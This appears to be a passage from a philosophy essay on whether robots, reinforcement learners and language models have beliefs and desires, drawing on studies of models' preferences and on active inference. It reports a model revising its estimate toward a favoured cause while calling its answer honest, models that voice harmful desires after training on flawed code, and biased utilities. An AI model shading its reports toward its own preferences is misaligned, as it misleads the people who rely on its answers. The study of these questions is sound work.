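| The cheese moves to B, in full view | Turns left | Turns right |
| The reward moves to B, and the cheese stays in A | Turns left | Turns left |

The planner's behaviour when it sees the cheese in B supports ascribing a goal to it. It does something new because its information has changed, before any reward has reinforced the new behaviour. Smith identifies desire with a disposition of this kind. We could extend the last test by informing the planner that the reward has moved. If it wanted cheese, it would still turn left, but if it wanted reward, it would turn right.

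But a single success would be weak evidence. A robot that had trained in many mazes with the cheese in view might have stored "turn right" as the move for cheese on the right, and it would pass the test without planning. A better test would block the right-hand corridor and open a long detour that neither robot has used. The more varied the changes a system copes with, the less plausible it is that it has a stored move for each.

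Like the rat that uses a model, the planner is a good example of a Humean agent. But engineers could build a planner that adopts as its goal whatever its map labels as good. If new evidence led it to relabel room B as good, it would set off for B. An anti-Humean could say that a belief had produced a new goal without a desire. A Humean could answer that the instruction to pursue whatever the map labels as good is itself a desire, which the planner had all along. May and his opponents disagree about Roberta in the same way, but in this case both sides could read the program. So this part of the dispute is about whether to count a disposition to move from beliefs to goals as a desire, not about how the system works.

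### When does a reward learner act for a reason?

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) asks whether researchers are right to call reinforcement learners "agents". A system meets the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency if it learns to produce outputs selectively in response to its inputs. Butlin points out that a system that learns from labelled examples, such as a program that sorts photographs, meets them too. Reward learning differs because it is sensitive to the *instrumental* value of outputs. When a robot trained by reward turns, it changes what it will sense next, and training favours turns whose later effects are good. The photograph sorter's labels don't affect which pictures come next. Butlin concludes that the robot is an agent and the photograph sorter is not.

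On this account both maze robots are agents. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reward learners can satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, but that those that use a model to search forward through possible actions, as the planner does, can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

Unlike Butlin, *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model the outcomes of its possible actions, which would exclude the table robot. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even systems like the table robot can have intentions. It compares them with people's fast, habitual thinking (System 1 in psychology) and observes that we have never had to decide whether intention belongs to that or to slower deliberation, because people use both. But this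 is also a reason to doubt the comparison, since someone who locks her door from habit could usually stop and think about it, while the table robot can only look up its next move. Butlin's position seems the most useful for assessing Smith's argument, because it lets us say that the table robot acts without implying that it has a motivating reason.

Interpretationists think, roughly, that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is a good way of explaining and predicting what it does, so on their view we need not look inside the robots. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this view, along with the view that beliefs and desires are dispositions, to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. One example is an agent that organises a party. Unless we ascribe that goal to it, little unifies its many conversations during the day or explains why the party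 gradually took shape. In the maze, "it wants the cheese and believes the cheese is in B" predicts the planner's moves well. This kind of explanation works for the table robot only until the cheese moves, and "it turns left" predicts that robot's moves better.

Haas describes a related contrast in the study of human choice. Traditional economists mainly say that people choose *as if* they were maximising some quantity, whereas neuroeconomists hold that the brain really does assign a value to each option, and they try to measure it. Haas also reports evidence that reward guides where people look, and that it guides their attention more precisely than location or salience does. If so, evaluation is a basic function of the mind that operates in perception as well as in choice. A system could then assign values without having desires in Smith's sense, since the values may only direct its gaze.

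### Do language models have stable preferences?

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then use reward to strengthen the responses they prefer. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether such models have beliefs and desires into questions about their internal representations and their dispositions to act. They argue that the models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation, including theories based on biological function. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. If they are right, a model that answers "A" has not stated a preference for A. But this would not rule out desires on Smith's account, which attributes desires to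 a cat that has never stated a preference.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious attempt to measure models' preferences, in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent. Finally, they looked for numbers, called utilities, that would predict each model's choices.

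Larger models were more consistent. The largest had cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, roughly as neuroeconomists do with brains. In another test, they described situations that led to good or bad outcomes with various probabilities, and the larger models tended to rate each situation by its likely outcomes. The effect disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

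Some of the preferences were disturbing. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny favouring any country if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

Other researchers doubt that the answers are so stable. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who found that measures of models' cultural values changed a great deal with the format and phrasing of the questions. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models state with the choices they make in particular situations, and found that the two could differ. It examined only three models, and had to leave one out of the comparison because it stayed neutral when asked about principles. *LLM-Derived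 Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that no single utility function could reproduce six models' numerical judgements about flights, flats and hotels. Those were judgements about what a *user* would want, so they do not contradict Mazeika and colleagues, but they show that a utility function does not always fit models' judgements well.

Consistent answers don't establish motivation, since a belief about which outcome is better could produce them, and so could knowledge of what people usually say. Humeans and anti-Humeans agree that a person can rank outcomes in a questionnaire and do nothing about any of them. If a model's rankings express desires in Smith's sense, those desires should affect what it does when it can bring about one of the outcomes.

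### Do the preferences move anything?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this directly. They first repeated the questionnaire with seven models and found consistent rankings that predicted about 94 per cent of further choices. Then they set the models writing tasks, including essays, grant abstracts and translations from Chinese. In one version of each task, the model read that if its work won a competition, the sponsor would fund something the model had ranked highly; in the other, the sponsor would fund something it had ranked low. Other language models judged pairs of texts without being told which version each text came from.

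If the models wanted the outcomes they had ranked highly, we would expect them to write better when such an outcome was at stake. But the judges preferred those texts only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the models to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models were capable of writing better. The offer of funding did affect the writing when success would have paid for something plainly harmful. The judges then preferred the texts in only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with texts written with no funding at stake.

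This is good evidence that a ranking on a questionnaire need not reflect a desire. It is weaker evidence that the models have no desires, because a model may not treat the competition as real, although the result with harmful causes suggests that it does not simply ignore the sponsor. Some of the seven models were also fairly small, such as GPT-5.4 mini.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from strategic games. It estimated how much weight models gave to a partner's payoff and to the environment, first from standard questionnaires and then from the games. Every model gave the environment a high weight in the questionnaires and a substantially lower one in the games. Researchers had previously found that answers to such questionnaires correlate with how people play, but they had tested only humans.

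Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, provide evidence on the other side. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user had a bet with a friend. In one version, an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and a lower one would send it to a bad cause. The other version reversed this. Both versions asked for the most accurate estimate, yet most models' estimates shifted to some degree in the direction that favoured the good cause.

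In one run, the money would go to the good cause only if Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, gave an estimate below 40 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, it first arrived at 54 million, then revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing its answer as honest. It kept revising until the estimate would bring about the good outcome, which is much closer to what Smith means by a desire than a questionnaire answer is. The estimate should have fitted the facts about giraffes, but it resembled the gambler's belief in his luck.

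It would be circular to infer a model's values from its bias and then explain the bias by those values. Betley and colleagues avoided this in one experiment by asking models which leisure activities they preferred, and separately asking them to choose at random between two activities on a user's behalf. For several models, the supposedly random choices tended to follow the stated preferences. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman looked for this kind of effect and did not find it.

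Perhaps preferences can sway easily influenced decisions, such as the choice of a number, without making a model write a better essay. That would not explain the money transfers. Betley and colleagues add that many of the biases are small, and that a model that acts on a value in one setting may not do so in another. On Smith's account, a desire need not prevail every time, but the fewer situations a preference affects, the less there is for a desire to explain.

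### The model and the character

One explanation is that the preferences belong to a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah 2026) starts from how a model continues a story. To continue one in which Linda asks David for a reference and David secretly wants the same job, a model has to keep track of what each of them believes and wants. On this view, later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, rather than turning the model into something else. The model then writes the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to ascribe beliefs and desires to this character, but less clearly sensible to ascribe them to the model.

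The evidence Marks and colleagues give includes some odd effects of training. When researchers trained models to write code with security flaws, the models began to express a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts asked for flawed code. Marks and colleagues explain that training makes the Assistant more like the sort of person the examples suggest, and that someone who slips flaws into code unasked is probably malicious, whereas someone who does so on request is only following instructions.

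A model could answer Mazeika's questions consistently without wanting anything, just as a novelist can write a consistent miser without caring about money. This explanation seems a serious rival to the view that the utilities are the model's own, but it fits some results less well than others. A character who cared which lives a sponsor saved should write a better essay when more is at stake, and Zhou and Ackerman's models did not. One could reply that the Assistant is a conscientious professional who works equally hard for every client, but it did work harder when the prompt urged it to.

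The comparison with fiction is also limited because, unlike a miser in a novel, the Assistant can transfer real money when it has access to a bank account. If the whole system reliably adjusts its actions to achieve some end, Smith's account and interpretationism give us reason to ascribe a desire to something, whether we call it the model or the character. Whether the desire belongs to the model or the character matters more for predicting what would happen if the model adopted a different character. Anthropic leaves open whether later training also gives models goals of their own, beyond producing plausible text.

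### Which accounts of direction of fit give a verdict?

On Smith's dispositional account, the planner in the maze clearly has a belief about where the cheese is and a desire to reach it, while the table robot has at most a disposition to turn left. The account also implies tests for language models, but the tests so far give conflicting results.

The account based on biological function also applies here if training with reward is similar enough to natural selection. The table robot's stored values would then have the same two functions as the rat's. But if the cheese and the reward always went together, there may be no fact about whether the planner's goal is for the cheese or for the reward. The same problem arises for a language model, since training may have kept its states because they led to helpful answers or because they led to answers that looked helpful.

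On Archer's account, we should ask what a system can infer. The planner uses the cheese's location as a premise to work out where a right turn would lead. It does not infer that it has reached the cheese from the value of reaching it. So the map entry is like a belief, but the goal is not. The table robot makes no inferences, so the account does not apply to it. A language model can draw conclusions from almost any sentence, but this shows what follows from the sentence, not whether the model believes it.

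Humberstone's account implies that neither robot has beliefs or desires, since neither has intentions about its own beliefs. The normative accounts of Zangwill and Gregory define desire in terms of rationality and reasons, so we can't apply them until we know whether anything can be reasonable or unreasonable for a robot. Butlin's claim that planners can act for reasons doesn't settle this, because it rests on their ability to search forward, and a critic could accept that they have this ability while denying that anything counts in favour of what they do. Velleman's account doesn't settle the planner's case either, because it offers no way to tell whether the planner regards reaching the cheese as something to be made true or merely calculates a route to it.

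## Can a system act on predictions alone?

The planner in the maze has a map and, stored separately, a value for reaching cheese. According to one influential theory, brains need only the map. Predictive processing is the view that the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives from the senses and works to reduce prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual signals. Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, extends this view to action. *Predictions not commands* explains that the brain can reduce error either by changing its predictions to fit the signals or by moving the body so that the signals fit its predictions. If action involves nothing more, people act without desires and the Humean theory is false.

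"Prediction" is a technical term here for whatever the brain's model of the world implies about incoming signals, so a prediction can be unconscious and can concern the present.

### Raising an arm

Suppose a woman's arm hangs by her side and she raises it. On a more traditional theory, her brain works out which commands would make her muscles lift the arm, and sends them. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, give a different account:

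1. Her brain sends a prediction down to the spinal cord of the signals that her muscles would produce if the arm were already up.
2. Nerve fibres bring the actual signals, which carry information about the length of the muscles and how fast it is changing.
3. In the spinal cord, one input excites the motor neurons and the other inhibits them, so only the difference between prediction and signal has any effect.
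4. This difference makes the muscles contract. The arm rises, and the signals from the muscles change.
5. Once the signals match the prediction, the difference is zero and the arm stops.

The prediction works like the temperature setting on a thermostat. Parr and colleagues say that treating the preferred state and the predicted state as equivalent is central to the theory. They connect this idea with an old explanation of Ouija boards, which says that people who strongly expect the pointer to move end up pushing it.

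But the woman's brain could also remove the error by accepting that her arm is down. What happens depends on how much weight, or "precision", it gives to the prediction and to the evidence. In the simplest case, the revised estimate is a weighted average:

revised estimate = (weight of prediction × prediction + weight of evidence × evidence) / (sum of the weights)

Suppose she predicts that her arm is raised, at 90 degrees, while her senses indicate that it is hanging down, at 0. If the prediction and the sensory evidence have equal weight, the estimate falls to 45 before the arm has moved. If the prediction has nine times the weight, the estimate falls only to 81, and most of the error remains for the muscles to remove. *A Duet for one* therefore proposes that the brain amplifies the error where it drives the muscles and reduces it where it would correct the prediction, because otherwise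 the evidence that she is not moving would stop her from moving. According to Limanowski, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *The Many Roles of Precision in Action*, only active inference requires the brain to play down the senses for movement to occur.

This requirement is hard to reconcile with how people move. Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, point out that someone reaching for a mug can keep track of her hand and correct the movement if something unexpectedly disturbs it. To do so, she has to represent both where her hand is and where she wants it, and one state cannot represent both. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish between the two kinds of information, but deny that this could be true of every level. This seems right, because reaching for a mug takes more than a set point, which may be all that a spinal reflex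 needs.

### The dark room

A more famous objection is that an agent that only reduces prediction error should find a dark, quiet place and stay there. *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015) describes an imaginary agent of this kind in a corner where its "sad, simple predictions" of darkness, silence and lack of food all come true.

Defenders of the theory usually reply that the objection misunderstands "surprise". In the theory, how surprising an outcome is depends on its probability according to the agent's own model:

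surprise = −ln P(outcome, given the model)

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that natural selection and learning have given most animals models in which dehydration, low blood sugar and long confinement in the dark are improbable. Such an animal would find the dark room very surprising, even if little happened there. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might not find it surprising.

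This answers the objection only if the model stays as it is. A prisoner who has spent a year in a dark cell has excellent evidence that tomorrow will be dark and expects it to be, but she still wants to get out. To explain this, the theory needs some predictions that do not adapt to the evidence, which its defenders call "optimistic" or "stubborn". *Perception versus action* (Shea 2013) describes a version in which part of the brain holds a target for blood sugar that it cannot revise. When blood sugar falls, sitting still does not reduce the error, so the animal has to find food.

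Shea concludes that if the brain holds some states fixed and changes the world to match them, those states have world-to-mind direction of fit, and the theory has not eliminated goals. Perception and action may both reduce error by the same kind of computation, but something still has to determine which predictions the brain revises and which it holds fixed.

The word "optimistic" does not help answer that question. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* points out that an agent that seeks out dark rooms would also expect its own characteristic states, and that expectation would not be optimistic.

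### Contaminated water

The philosopher Colin Klein thinks the dark room is only the most vivid case of a general difficulty about motivation. In *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) observes that the theory's basic tools include no desires, drives or reward signals. He adds that correcting errors takes time, which an animal does not have when a lion is approaching.

In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum report another of Klein's arguments, which builds on David Lewis's claim that any values can go with any credences. Suppose a man drinks because his brain predicts "When I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction must resist evidence, or he would learn from a long, thirsty walk that he goes without water when thirsty. But if he learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction has to change at once. The predictive theory could add "unless the water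 is contaminated", but it would need a similar exception for everything else that might make drinking a bad idea. A Humean can say more simply that the man's other beliefs stay the same and he no longer wants the water.

Andy Clark replies to such worries in *Beyond desire?* (2019) by arguing that desires are webs of prior beliefs, some of which can bring about actions, and that "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire". Junker and colleagues explain that, for Clark, these predictions differ in how far into the future they extend, and their motivating force depends on their precision. The man could then stop drinking because his brain gives more weight to a prediction of staying healthy.

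Clark's reply shifts the problem to precision, because we now need to know how the brain gives more weight to exactly those predictions it would be good to fulfil without already representing what is good. Junker and colleagues also ask what a donkey would do halfway between two equally attractive bales of hay if its predictions of eating each were equally precise. Random noise in the brain might break the tie, though they reply that the options would then no longer be equal. The donkey seems a less serious problem than the water example, since most theories need some arbitrary way of breaking ties.

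### A formula for choosing what to do

In 2015, Friston and colleagues published a version of active inference in which an agent compares courses of action, called policies, before it acts. It gives each policy π a score called expected free energy:

G(π) = D[Q(o given π) ‖ P(o given C)] + E[H(P(o given s))]

The score is the policy's *risk* plus its *expected ambiguity*. Here o is what the agent might observe, and s is a hidden state of the world. Q(o given π) is how likely the agent thinks each observation is if it follows the policy π. P(o given C) is the probability distribution that represents its preferences. D measures how far the first distribution diverges from the second, and is zero when they are the same. H measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the state of the world, and E averages this over the states it expects under the policy. The lower a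 policy's score, the more likely the agent is to follow it.

Suppose an agent in a dark room will observe either a meal or no meal. It believes the probability of a meal is 0.1 if it stays and 0.7 if it leaves. Its preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to a meal and 0.1 to no meal. To keep the sums simple, assume that each policy, staying or leaving, leads to just one hidden state, inside or outside.

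| Policy | Chance of a meal | Risk | Expected ambiguity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10% | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Leave | 70% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Leaving has the better score, although it makes the outcome less predictable. If the agent has the same beliefs but the preferences of a hunger striker, 0.1 for a meal and 0.9 for none, staying scores 0.3 and leaving 1.6, so it will probably stay. If its preferences are 0.5 for each, both policies score 0.7 and it has no reason to prefer either. It would then favour leaving only if it could learn something about the state of the world by going outside, because the formula also gives better scores to policies that reduce uncertainty. This explains why a well-fed agent might explore.

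So the formula answers the dark-room objection only because it includes the distribution over preferred outcomes. The agent has the same beliefs about meals in all three cases.

### Is the theory anti-Humean?

Defenders of active inference often describe this distribution as another belief. Friston and colleagues define preferred outcomes as those an agent expects in advance to bring about through its behaviour. On this view, the agent leaves the room because it believes it is the kind of creature that eats.

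Junker and colleagues think this description is misleading. "Belief" here means a probability distribution, which can have either direction of fit, depending on how the rest of the system uses it. They describe an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. In the usual computer models, its expectations and preferences are in separate tables, and learning about the surroundings changes only the expectations. They conclude that this agent has Humean beliefs and desires, whereas the earlier version of the theory, which relied on stubborn predictions, was anti-Humean and could not explain how agents learn what is valuable.

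In 2022, Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer similarly argued that some terms in the formula play the role of desires in the ordinary sense, with world-to-mind direction of fit. Yon and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that such models might bring the distinction back. They said they would welcome this, partly because some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. This is hard to explain if urges and beliefs are the same kind of state.

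It matters for this argument that preferences change differently from expectations. Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 model by Sajid and colleagues in which an agent learns to prefer whatever it observes most often. In their illustration, a visitor to an Italian village happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that he enjoys spaghetti, and eats it for the rest of his life. In the simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles. Such an agent has a separate table of preferences, but it ends up wanting roughly what it expects. Humeans should not count it as a good example of a creature with desires. It is not a good model of people either, because people can dislike a dish after one bite.

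Some defenders think that Friston's free energy principle settles the question in favour of a "desert landscape", a view of the mind without goals or rewards. According to the principle, anything that keeps itself in existence will behave as if it were predicting its surroundings and reducing its errors. But Yon and colleagues note that this applies to bacteria and birch trees too, so the principle cannot establish whether people have desires. At most, it implies that any desires they have must be consistent with their staying alive for a while.

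### Is Smith's definition too generous?

The prediction that the woman's arm is raised looks like a desire by Michael Smith's definition. It persists when her muscles signal that the arm is down, and it makes the arm rise. A Humean could say that active inference researchers have discovered how desires work and renamed them predictions.

The same reasoning seems to apply to a thermostat, though. Its setting of 20 degrees persists when the room is at 17 and causes the boiler to turn on. The reasoning also seems to apply to an insomniac who is convinced that he will lie awake. His conviction persists despite every sign that he is getting drowsy, and the worry it causes keeps him awake, although he does not want to be.

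Smith can exclude these cases by appealing to his fuller account, on which a desire disposes someone to do whatever she believes would satisfy it. The insomniac is not disposed to make himself coffee, and the thermostat will not close a window. But the prediction in the woman's spinal cord also fails this test, because it can only work the muscles it is connected to. The agent in the dark room passes, because if it learned that someone was about to bring food to the room, it would stay, with the same preferences. So the more closely a predictive system resembles a person who acts for reasons, the more clearly part of it satisfies Smith's definition.

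The arm example also gives some support to Smith's argument that no state could be both a belief and a desire with the same content. In these models, giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it, so the better a state works as a desire that the arm be up, the worse it works as a belief that the arm is up. Unlike in Smith's argument, though, the conflict here is a matter of degree.

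However, it does not vindicate him against someone who thinks that Ruth's moral belief moved her. Junker and colleagues use "desire" for any pro-attitude, and they allow that preferred outcomes could include judgements about which actions are morally good. The formula would work just as well if Ruth's belief that she ought to help could set her preferences. It requires a standard for comparing outcomes that is separate from her beliefs about what will happen, but that standard could still depend on her beliefs about what is good.

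### Asking for a high score

Engineers have built systems that choose their moves by prediction in a more literal sense. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues trained a model on records of games, some played well and some badly. Each move in the records came with the number of points the player went on to win. The model learned to predict the next move from the situation and that number. To make it play, someone requests a high score, and the program carries out whatever move the model predicts. After each move, the program subtracts any points won from the requested score. The model's scores correlated closely with the scores requested, so it would also play badly if someone requested a low score.

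The model itself seems to have no preference for winning. It contains information about how games go at many levels of skill, and the person who enters the target score supplies the goal. During the game, that target works somewhat like a desire, since it persists until the model has scored the points and leads to different moves in different situations. But the model has learned which moves accompany high scores, which is not the same as learning which moves are likely to produce them.

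Suppose one option in a game always earns 50 points, while another earns 100 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every player in the records who scored 100 took the gamble. If we ask for 100, the model will predict the gamble, which earns 10 points on average. Paster, McIlraith and Ba described this problem in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) and proposed asking instead for the average score that a way of playing earns. Other researchers reintroduced the learned values used in ordinary reinforcement learning, partly because models of this kind were poor at combining the good parts of different games.

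In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), Lee and colleagues removed the need for a person to type in the target score. A single model learned dozens of Atari games and predicted which scores were likely. The program then shifted these probabilities towards higher scores before choosing one to aim for. The engineers wrote this shift as a fixed rule, and no evidence about the game changes it. It does the same job as the distribution of preferred outcomes in active inference. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues applied a related method to language models by marking passages of training text as good or bad, then requesting good text.

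We could also remove the score and train a model only to predict the next move. The program would still carry out the model's predictions, so the model would play roughly like the people in its records. In that sense, a system can act on predictions alone. To find out whether it also had a goal, we would have to test it as we tested the maze robots, by changing the game so that the familiar moves lose and letting the model see the change. If it kept predicting what those people would have done, it would have no goal of its own to explain its moves, and so no motivating reason in Smith's sense.
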